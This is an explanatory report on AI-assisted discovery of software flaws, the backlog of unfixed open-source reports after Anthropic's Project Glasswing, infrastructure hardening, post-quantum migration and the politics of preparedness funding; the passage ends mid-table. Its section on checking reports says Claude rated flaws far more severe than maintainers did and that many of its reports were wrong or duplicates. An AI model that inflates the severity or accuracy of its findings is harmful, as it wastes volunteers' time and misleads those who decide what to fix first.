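DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest to test whether machines could find and fix software flaws without human help. Teams built systems that combined language models with older testing tools. In the August 2025 final, seven systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code to which the organisers had added 63 artificial flaws. Teams earned points for finding flaws and for patching them quickly and accurately.

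DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). On average, they submitted a patch in 45 minutes. In the semi-final a year earlier, systems found 37 per cent of the flaws and patched 25 per cent.

The widely quoted cost of about $152 is per task, not per repaired flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could be a patch, a demonstration that a flaw was real, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 artificial and 11 real flaws they produced patches for. One team working alone should spend less, because seven teams were searching the same code, but its computing costs would still exclude the salaries of the people who built the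 system.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11 of the 12 in programs written in Java, but for none of the six in C, an older language used in much of the internet's basic software. The sample is small, but it suggests that the systems could not always fix the flaws they found.

DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to use their systems on important software and work with its maintainers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. Their systems are open source, so others who run them pay only for the computing. Trent Brunson of the second-placed team, Trail of Bits, said a company using a commercial model could spend $50,000 or $75,000 without realising it and get little useful information.

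### Project Glasswing

Since the contest, general-purpose models have become much better at this work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic test, models found under 20 per cent of flaws at the start of 2025 and more than 85 per cent in 2026.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The project was a deliberate attempt to use an adaptation buffer, letting these organisations look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed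 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier Anthropic model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It paid six outside security firms to reproduce the results, judge how serious they were and write reports for maintainers.

Other companies run similar programmes. OpenAI launched a security tool called Aardvark in late 2025 and, after Glasswing, two more programmes called Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code* notes that Amazon and Microsoft use AI agents internally to find and repair flaws. Google DeepMind announced in October 2025 that its agent CodeMender, which finds flaws and writes patches, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months.

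### How many flaws have been fixed

Estimates of how many of the flaws Anthropic found in open-source software have been fixed differ widely. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts 217 and calls the result a "staggering failure". Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives 629. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the dashboard includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck counts only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger.

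VulnCheck's figure of only 15 new fixes since September has the same weakness. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 fixes on the dashboard in early September, so the broader count rose by 208 in about two months. The broader count is the better measure of repair, but it still shows maintainers falling behind. The figures for May come from Anthropic's first update and from the dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026), a security mailing list.

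| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,600 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 421 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. They released three or four fixes a day throughout, even though the total number of reports roughly doubled after early September. At the average rate since May, fixing the remaining 4,458 flaws would take almost four years, even if no more arrived.

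That estimate is probably too high. Some reports are wrong, Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement, and maintainers have had little time to act on the newest reports. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. If only a quarter of those describe real flaws, about 2,000 flaws remain, and fixing them would still take more than a year and a half.

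A lack of money and access to AI doesn't fully explain the delay. Anthropic found in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed time to design fixes. Security experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also see repair as the bottleneck.

### Who checks the reports

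Someone has to confirm that a flaw exists before maintainers can repair it. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 (17 per cent) of the 37,966 possible flaws Anthropic had identified. They had confirmed 6,009 of these, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through this process. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it lacks the capacity to report many confirmed flaws.

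In October Anthropic introduced a faster route, in which projects can ask for free scans and receive the results, along with a suggested patch, without human review. Maintainers who choose this take over the checking that Anthropic was paying for. The service suits projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026). A neglected library with one overstretched volunteer is therefore a poor candidate, although it may need the help most.

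The firms' 94 per cent confirmation rate is a weaker guide to a maintainer's workload than it seems, because it includes real bugs that were already reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Results were much worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours with colleagues examining five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed, and only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. Of 34 later reports that the project published, curl rejected 19, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Programmers have tested curl's code unusually thoroughly, so other projects may get more from the same scans.

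Claude also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the two highest categories, while maintainers put only 51.3 per cent there. If a maintainer has 20 reports marked urgent and about half are marked wrongly, the maintainer cannot rely on the labels to decide which to handle first.

An AI company can send a report at very little cost, but a volunteer can spend all afternoon reading it. This spillover is harmful when the report is wrong or repeats another. Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system, said in May that the project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the roughly 1,650 duplicates in the company's ledger as repeats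 of its own findings, many of which it had already sent to maintainers, although VulnCheck takes them as a sign that other people found the flaws first.

Some projects have started to protect their time. In January curl stopped paying rewards for reports after a flood of poor AI-generated ones. Since late October it has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, where people can see what others have already sent.

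Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them may help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that verifies every flaw and attaches evidence that maintainers can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. Its average of eight reports per project is about the same as Anthropic's, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference in fix rates, but differences in the projects and the age of the reports might.

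### Companies that repair their own products

Large software companies have much stronger reasons to fix known flaws than open-source maintainers do. Their customers can switch to competitors, they employ the people who wrote the code, and they can often send updates directly to users. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By the same date, open-source maintainers had fixed only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says much of the difference arises because businesses repair their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on coordination with outsiders.

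Glasswing's partners also release many fixes that aren't counted in Anthropic's public figures. The security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release, and the software company Oracle was fixing its products several times faster than before. The 12 per cent fixed in open-source projects is therefore a poor estimate of the share fixed across all software.

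Companies that sell open-source software also have a reason to repair it. Red Hat's *Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings* describes finding and fixing flaws as part of the company's value to its customers. Red Hat and its parent IBM have backed Lightwell, a project to secure open-source packages for businesses, with $5 billion. If the companies return their fixes to the original projects, everyone who uses the code will benefit. But Lightwell serves its customers, so it may leave out packages that matter mainly to people who don't pay for support.

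Even the richest companies have struggled to fix flaws in their software. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in May as the company raced to repair flaws that Mythos had found. Microsoft's difficulty can't come from a lack of money, or from the benefits of repairs going mostly to others. Banks have told the software firm Chainguard that they have found flaws they are not equipped to fix.

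AI companies have more incentive to find flaws than to fix them. Finding thousands of flaws demonstrates what a model can do, creates demand for security products and helps protect code that the company itself uses. It also attracts much more attention than a good fix by an unpaid maintainer. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and complains that Anthropic has not released enough detail for others to check its results.

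The form of their support also matters. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for using its models to improve open-source security. Its direct donations had come to $4 million. Credits can pay for searching for flaws, running tests and drafting patches, but not for the living expenses of a maintainer who would like to spend three days a week reviewing those patches.

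### Where the shortage is

Money for finding flaws in widely used software no longer looks scarce. Some flaws will remain hidden, especially in obscure projects, but finding more in a project that can't handle its existing reports would do little for security. It could do harm if the extra reports delayed the repair of a serious flaw.

Too little work goes into confirming and fixing flaws in open-source projects. The work needed looks affordable for a single large company or government. If checking a flaw and writing, testing and releasing a fix takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, dealing with all 4,458 outstanding reports would cost about $9 million, and dealing with all 37,966 possible flaws would cost about $76 million.

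Spending the money well would be harder. The outstanding reports concern up to 680 projects, averaging about 130 hours of work each, and much of that work needs someone who knows the code. Funders would have to pay hundreds of existing maintainers for a few weeks each. A central team could help check the reports, but it would need time to learn hundreds of unfamiliar programs, and maintainers would still have to review its patches.

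Since the spring, companies and foundations have launched at least five initiatives to handle the large number of flaw reports, including Lightwell and the Linux Foundation's Akrites. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to receive reports and coordinate repairs. The White House said the programme would use the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it came with little or no new money. Coordination can prevent duplicate reports, but people still have to write the patches.

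AI may also ease the shortage. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic's long-term aim is to automate most checking and patching. DARPA's contest showed that machines can already produce some patches within an hour. For now, Claude Security requires a person to approve every patch. A maintainer whose software runs on millions of machines has good reason to insist on that, since a faulty fix could break all of those machines.

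By early November, almost seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had still fixed only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Open-weight models have recently taken less time than that to match public closed ones. Maintainers may have repaired the most dangerous flaws first, and only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic are known to have been exploited. But the count would also be low if attackers simply lacked comparable models. Funding maintainers before Glasswing began could have left them with fewer old flaws and more people who knew the code when the reports arrived.

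## Protecting water, power and hospitals

A large software company can often install a fix on thousands of its own machines within a day. A water utility that needs the same fix may have to wait for the maker of its pump controllers to include it in an update, and then for a day when the pumps can stop. Meanwhile, intruders can study the published fix to find the flaw it repairs.

### Why fixes arrive late

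American utilities started connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). A controller can run a pump for 20 years or more, and its manufacturer often stops updating it before it is replaced.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes what happened after programmers fixed Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL. Owners of ordinary web servers could upgrade quickly, but owners of industrial control systems had to wait while the manufacturer adopted the corrected code, rebuilt the device's built-in software, tested it and sent out an update. This took weeks, and some devices never got the fix because the manufacturer had gone out of business. Hospitals have the same problem with scanners and infusion pumps, whose software they can't safely change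 themselves.

Operators also need to know what systems they have. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax received a warning about a critical flaw and patched its systems within days, but missed one old application. Two months later, attackers broke in through that application and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had recommended keeping an accurate inventory and automating patching. Equifax had a security department, whereas in a small utility the person who installs updates may also run the billing system.

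Downtime also delays fixes, because a treatment plant runs day and night and can't simply restart its computers overnight as an office can. Before restarting a controller, staff have to switch to manual operation or rely on stored water, and they need a way to restore the previous version if the update fails. Many operators therefore hold fixes until a planned shutdown, which may be months away.

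### Hardening beyond patches

Since some fixes will come late or never, operators need defences that work even when their machines have known flaws. The most useful is often to separate the office network from the one that controls equipment, so that a clerk who opens a malicious email doesn't give an intruder access to the pumps. Operators also have to close or guard the remote connections their contractors use, so contractors may have to drive to the site. Replacing old controllers with ones that can check passwords and accept updates is slower, because engineers have to reprogram and test each one.

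Other measures limit the damage after a break-in. Staff can learn to run a plant by hand, or a ward on paper charts. Keeping spare controllers avoids a long wait for replacements. Operators should include the settings of industrial equipment in their backups, keep a copy offline and practise restoring it. Suppose a town's tanks hold one day's water. Residents may never notice an attack if trained staff can take over by hand in four hours, but they will have no running water for two days if it takes three days.

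Manual operation also protects against ordinary breakdowns, but it requires enough people who know the plant. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace workers in critical infrastructure, leaving fewer chances for a person to step in. A utility that saves money by replacing workers with AI could lose the ability to operate manually just as attacks become more common.

A utility could disconnect an exposed controller within a week and separate its networks within months, but replacing all its controllers could take years. Even a short adaptation buffer therefore leaves time for some useful hardening.

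### Organisations that trail in security

Murphy and Stone call organisations that invest little in security and patch late "trailing-edge organizations". They argue that this neglect used to be fairly safe because there were far more vulnerable targets than skilled attackers. Suppose an attack takes $5,000 of an expert's time and has a 10 per cent chance of earning a $20,000 ransom. The expected return is only $2,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same organisation becomes worth attacking even though its defences are no weaker than before.

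AI also lets less skilled people launch attacks and makes culprits harder to identify, which weakens the threat of arrest. It shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attack. One of the two researchers used a 2024 AI model to write working attacks for several serious flaws within hours, from little more than the published descriptions and the code's change history.

AI also helps defenders. It could keep an inventory of machines, and might have found the application Equifax forgot. But every organisation has different equipment, so somebody has to adapt these tools to it and keep paying to run them.

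Murphy and Stone argue against waiting until attacks increase to spend the money, because security specialists are already scarce and would be much harder to hire if everyone wanted them at once. Modernisation can also take years, during which the attacks would continue. They also argue that much of the harm falls on other people, which gives governments a reason to act even where an organisation has none.

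There is good evidence that many organisations lag in basic security, though most of it doesn't come from utilities. In a British government survey from 2025, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication. Businesses without such a policy may still patch quickly, since many small firms let their computers update automatically. But late patching has caused great harm before. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came two months after Microsoft had released a fix, and it disrupted Britain's National Health Service and cost more than $4 billion worldwide.

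Events in 2026 support part of the forecast. Google reported in November that criminals were using AI to work backwards from security patches to the flaws they repair (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press, 2026). Defenders also have far more fixes to install. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so the number of updates grows more slowly than the number of fixes, but each update changes more of the system.

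A surge of attacks on organisations that have fallen behind is harder to see. By mid-November, researchers knew of 1,363 flaws that attackers had exploited, out of about 100,000 disclosed in 2026. That figure doesn't show how many organisations were hit, since one flaw can expose thousands. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in the spring that the country faced about four "nationally significant" attacks a week. Futurescot reports that he attributed these mainly to hostile states, directly or indirectly, and not to amateurs with new tools. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. If that forecast is right, operators have time to separate their networks but probably not to replace all their old equipment.

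### When the patch causes the outage

Patching quickly has its own risks. Over about a week in November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack.

The outage most clearly linked to security patching took down an internal classified network at the NSA. The agency called the work routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said systems had failed to restart after patching for flaws in PHP, a language used by many websites. AI had helped find those flaws. The link is weaker for the other outages. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, but didn't say what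 the fix was for. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update. Security experts quoted by The Straits Times think hurried patching was probably a major factor overall, because emergency fixes often go into core systems within hours and without full testing.

An operator therefore has to weigh the risk that a patch will stop the plant against the risk of a break-in before the patch is installed. Suppose a patch has a 2 per cent chance of stopping a plant if staff install it at once, and a 0.5 per cent chance if they test it for two weeks first. If a failed patch and a break-in would do equal harm, waiting makes sense as long as the chance of a break-in through that flaw during those two weeks is below 1.5 per cent. If a break-in would do ten times as much harm, the limit falls to 0.15 per cent.

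Waiting to patch is probably reasonable for most flaws, since attackers are known to have exploited only about one in 73 of this year's flaws anywhere. It would be reckless for a flaw that criminals are already using against machines connected to the internet. Separating networks also helps, because it lowers the chance of a break-in and gives staff more time to test patches. Requiring every operator to install every patch within two days could make water and power less reliable.

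### Who loses and who pays

Suppose a small water utility serving 2,000 households has a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack that stops the water for a week. The attack would cost the utility $40,000 in repairs and lost sales, and residents $2 million in closed businesses, bottled water and illness. Hardening its systems would cost the utility $20,000 a year and prevent four out of five such attacks. This would save the utility an average of only $1,600 a year, but would save residents $80,000.

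Many American water utilities belong to the towns they serve, so the residents who would suffer from weak defences also pay the bills. Each household would get protection worth $40 for $10, so a refusal to pay can't be explained as free riding or an ordinary spillover. More likely, the residents don't know about the risk, and the board doesn't want to explain a higher bill for protection nobody can see.

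Small size is a harder problem to solve. If a village of 200 households needs the same $20,000 programme, each household would pay $100 for the same $40 of protection, and the village would be right to refuse. If ten such villages shared one programme and one specialist, each household could pay $10. A shared service may therefore help very small utilities more than separate grants would.

An investor-owned power company usually uses customers' bills to recover the costs its regulator has approved. Customers therefore pay for prevention, and they also bear most of the harm from a blackout, which can cost them far more than the company loses in sales. The company's incentives depend on the regulator's rules, which in America usually let it earn a return on approved equipment but only recover what it spends on wages. A $10 million control system might bring in $700,000 of profit a year, whereas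 spending $1 million on staff to install patches earns nothing, and reduces profit if it exceeds what the regulator allowed. The company may therefore be more willing to replace old controllers than to maintain them. Regulators can correct this, but they must judge how much security is enough while knowing less than the company does, a difficulty like the one in Auray and Loss's model.

A rural hospital has strong reasons of its own to prevent a cyberattack. If its computers fail, it can't send bills and may have to turn ambulances away. Patients suffer most, since the next emergency department may be an hour's drive away, and the hospital there has to find beds for them. But the rural hospital's own losses could easily justify better backups. If it takes in $100,000 a day, a three-week shutdown would delay or destroy $2.1 million of income.

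The difficulty is finding the money beforehand. Medicare reimburses many of the smallest rural hospitals for its share of their costs. If Medicare patients account for half of a hospital's costs, Medicare would eventually cover about $100,000 of a $200,000 project. The hospital would have to find the other half, because private insurers won't pay more per operation to cover a new firewall. A loan or an advance payment might be enough for some hospitals, but those that already lose money would need a grant.

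### Public support and its withdrawal

A US government grant programme created in 2021 has helped state and local governments with cybersecurity. States must pass at least 80 per cent of the money to local services. In June, associations of these governments asked for $300 million a year, roughly the programme's previous funding, and bills in both houses of Congress would extend it to 2033 (SC Media, *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants*, 2026). Restoring the programme was state technology chiefs' top request to Congress in September (Quinlan, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, 2026). Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for it in November (StateTech Magazine, *States to Congress*, 2026).

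Even if the grants were paid in full, the local share of the $300 million would come to only about $2,700 for each of the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, enough for about two days of a consultant's time at $150 an hour. States can get more for the money by buying services for many towns at once, and many have moved towards such "whole-of-state" plans. Some officials have criticised the requirement to match federal money.

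Federal support for sharing information has also shrunk. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which supports state and local governments with their cybersecurity, lost its federal funding in 2025 and turned to membership fees. Sending a warning to one more town costs almost nothing, so a fee keeps out poor towns while saving very little. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Mark Warner to restore the funding.

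A stopgap measure keeps legal protection in place for companies that share data about cyberattacks, but only until 11 December. Banks and utilities want Congress to extend that protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Renewal would cost the government very little, so a tight budget can't explain the delay.

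Rules for water systems have also been weak. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, with support from water industry associations, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. A 2018 law still requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and plan for emergencies, but it sets no minimum level of security and doesn't cover most American community water systems, which are smaller.

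In the spring Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced £90 million in new money to help small and medium-sized businesses improve their security, partly by adopting Cyber Essentials, a government standard for basic protection. The government would also ask larger organisations to sign a pledge making security a responsibility of the board. The fund amounts to about £64 for each of Britain's roughly 1.4 million small and medium-sized businesses with employees. It could achieve more by concentrating on firms that supply hospitals and utilities.

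Murphy and Stone would also subsidise security audits for small organisations, and let people sue companies that lose their data after failing to meet a legal minimum for security. They concede that lawsuits would influence large companies more than small ones. An audit helps a small utility only if somebody then pays for the repairs, as Equifax's neglected audit shows.

### Replacing cryptography

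Computers use public-key cryptography to set up private connections and check that a software update comes from its maker. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

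Three days earlier, the NSA had urged owners of national security systems to switch to the new standards faster. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that critical infrastructure also depends on cryptography, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. This should especially worry hospitals, because medical records stay sensitive for decades. Water utilities hold less data of this kind and have more to fear from forged commands or updates.

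Switching to quantum-resistant encryption takes a lot of work. The NSA instructs operators to list where they use public-key cryptography, modernise their key-management systems, upgrade their internet connections, and decide what to do about equipment they can't patch (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. An executive order this year moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. The AI companies have plenty of money and engineers and can change much of their own software, though so far they have only announced a schedule. Few utilities have any of these advantages. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a security company that stands to gain from the switch, expects critical infrastructure and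 other organisations short of money and staff to struggle most.

Smaller operators will get part of the upgrade from their suppliers. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, promised to help make this transition across the internet. A hospital that keeps its email and records with a cloud company may need to do little for those services, but it would still have to deal with its old scanners. Similarly, a utility would still have to deal with its pump controllers.

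For many small operators, other work is more urgent than the switch to the new standards. The NCSC urged organisations to follow its existing timelines, and Horne advised most users to improve their general security and take a measured approach. A utility whose controllers still have their factory passwords should change the passwords first. When it buys new controllers, it should choose ones whose cryptography it can replace with a software update. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It found no practical way to break them, but a controller bought in 2027 may have to last until the 2040s.

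## What governments spend on preparation, and why

A government can overcome free riding within its borders by taxing everyone who benefits from a defence and using the money to buy it. But the politicians who decide whether to do this have to win elections, and preventing an epidemic may win them few votes if voters don't notice that it was prevented.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence comes from American natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined election results, disaster damage and federal spending for more than 3,000 counties over the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparation, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, to see whether the president's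 party did better there after the government spent more.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the share of the vote for the president's party by about 0.8 percentage points. Preparation spending had no detectable effect, and any effect within the margin of error is at most about a sixth as large. These results call for some caution because presidents don't hand out relief at random. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more of it, although Healy and Malhotra adjust for each county's previous vote.

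Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief, so a president who spent $1 billion on relief would gain about 37,000 votes. The same money spent on preparation would gain none. Yet they found that raising preparation spending by 1 per cent, or $6.7 million, over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. Flood barriers keep preventing damage in later cycles, and after allowing for wear and the lower value of later savings, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar spent.

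That figure is an average, and its margin of error runs from about $3 to $27. New projects might also save less than past ones if officials had already chosen the most urgent. But even $3 would be a good return. Yet between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparation.

Healy and Malhotra also looked for the reason. The wait for a project to finish does not seem to explain it, because projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either. Who received the money seems to matter more, since relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. People may value a cheque more than a cleared road, or they may find it easier to tell where a cheque came from.

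*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do want governments to prepare for disasters. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent would give priority to prevention and 20 per cent to relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also favoured prevention. Prevention remained more popular than relief after people had read arguments for both, and respondents rewarded hypothetical governors more for spending on prevention. Support for prevention was also strong in a follow-up survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent.

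Both findings can be true if voters want preparation but don't know who has provided it. Survey respondents are told what an imaginary governor did, whereas real voters have to find out for themselves. Gilens and colleagues found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures, which fits this explanation because ballot measures also put the question to voters directly. Politicians may misread the public too. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparation.

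This is fairly encouraging for shared defences, because telling voters what a politician has done is easier than changing what they want. But many of these defences are even harder to notice than a flood barrier. Few people will see the laboratory that sequences their sewage or know that somebody has patched the controller on a pump.

### Panic and neglect

Spending on pandemics tends to surge during an outbreak and fall once people feel safe, a pattern often called the cycle of panic and neglect. Money that arrives during the panic is too late to prevent the outbreak, and it often runs out before laboratories have built a stable staff, as the emergency funds behind American genomic surveillance did. A country that spreads $1 billion evenly over ten years might keep a detection network running throughout. If it instead spends everything in the two years after an outbreak, it will have no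 network for the other eight, when the next pandemic is more likely to begin.

Emergency money can also arrive slowly. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared Covid an international emergency on 30 January 2020. A month later, the WHO and United Nations emergency funds had together allocated only $23.9 million, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fixing the broken pandemic financing system*.

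In 2021 the G20, a group of major economies, asked a panel of mostly economic and financial experts how to pay for pandemic preparation. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021) called for at least $15 billion a year in new international money. Of this, $10 billion would go through a new fund, with countries agreeing in advance how much each would contribute. Countries would also have to spend more at home, bringing the total to about $35 billion a year. The panel estimated that a major pandemic costs government budgets 300 times that annual total, so the programme would pay for itself in public money alone if it prevented one such pandemic in 300 years.

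The World Bank now hosts a smaller version, the Pandemic Fund, which gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. It started in 2022 with $1.4 billion in pledges, while campaigners put the need at $10.5 billion, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. Two years later it sought at least $2 billion more, but had secured $982 million by the end of its main fundraising event, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*.

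The Pandemic Fund (2026) reports that it had raised nearly $3 billion from 28 contributors by June 2026. In more than three and a half years, it had raised less than the G20 panel wanted such a fund to receive every four months. It had awarded $1.4 billion in grants, to which international partners had added $6.1 billion and the recipient countries $4.0 billion. Partners might have spent some of their money anyway, but even with all of it included, the grants and the partners' money come to only about $2 billion a year.

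The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) puts demand for its grants at more than six times the money available, so a lack of projects doesn't explain the shortfall. Governments will apply for grants whether or not they can use them well, but the early results are promising. The projects have trained more than 140,000 health workers and tracked 31 outbreaks. In about half of those outbreaks, countries met the target of seven days to detect the outbreak, one to report it and seven to respond.

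In October, health officials and drug company executives at a summit in Berlin urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence" rather than optional health spending. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*, describes this as a response to shrinking health and aid budgets. The comparison with defence is useful because governments pay for armies every year even though voters can't see the wars those armies deter. But armies usually have an identifiable enemy, and military contracts bring jobs to many politicians' districts. A defence ministry might also prefer to stockpile vaccines at home than to fund a laboratory in the country where an outbreak is likely to start.

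### Benefits across borders

Governments usually prevent free riding by taxing everyone who benefits, but they cannot tax people in other countries. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2021) calls the result "a failure to finance global public goods" and argues that no international system exists to coordinate the necessary investment.

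The G20 panel's figures help to show how much of the shortfall free riding can explain. They imply that a major pandemic costs governments about $10.5 trillion. If spending $15 billion a year internationally lowered the annual chance of a major pandemic by one percentage point, governments would together save an average of $105 billion a year. A country that bears 3 per cent of the cost of pandemics would save about $3.2 billion, so it wouldn't pay the whole $15 billion alone. But it would gain from an agreement in which every country paid in proportion to its losses, because its own share would be only $450 million.

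A country that bears 25 per cent of the cost, however, would save about $26 billion a year. It would come out ahead even if it paid the entire bill alone. Free riding between states therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the money would reduce the risk much less than in this example. The largest economies may each be waiting for another to pay. Their politicians may also have even less to gain from preparation abroad than at home, because voters in Ohio won't see a new laboratory open in Kinshasa, even though it might protect them.

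The G20 panel's agreed shares would have given each country some assurance that the others would pay. The Pandemic Fund relies on voluntary pledges instead, so a finance minister who wants to save money can cut their country's contribution without breaking any agreement.

Governments find it easier to agree on principles than on obligations. In October the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemic preparedness with only three votes against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). The United Nations' July draft, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), describes the world as "still insufficiently prepared" and recognises that states bear the primary responsibility for the health of their own peoples. National budgets reflect that responsibility, but they leave no one responsible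 for funding benefits that everyone shares. Sassmannshausen reports that negotiations over sharing pathogen samples are deadlocked, and the WHO's Pandemic Agreement can't come into force until they succeed.

### Britain's October package

On 24 October 2026, a few days before its autumn Budget, the British government announced a package of more than £600 million for AI. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £621 million in itemised spending, about two-thirds of it for security.

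| Programme | Public money |
|---|---:|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million |
| Rest of the National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including monitoring and countermeasures | £65 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
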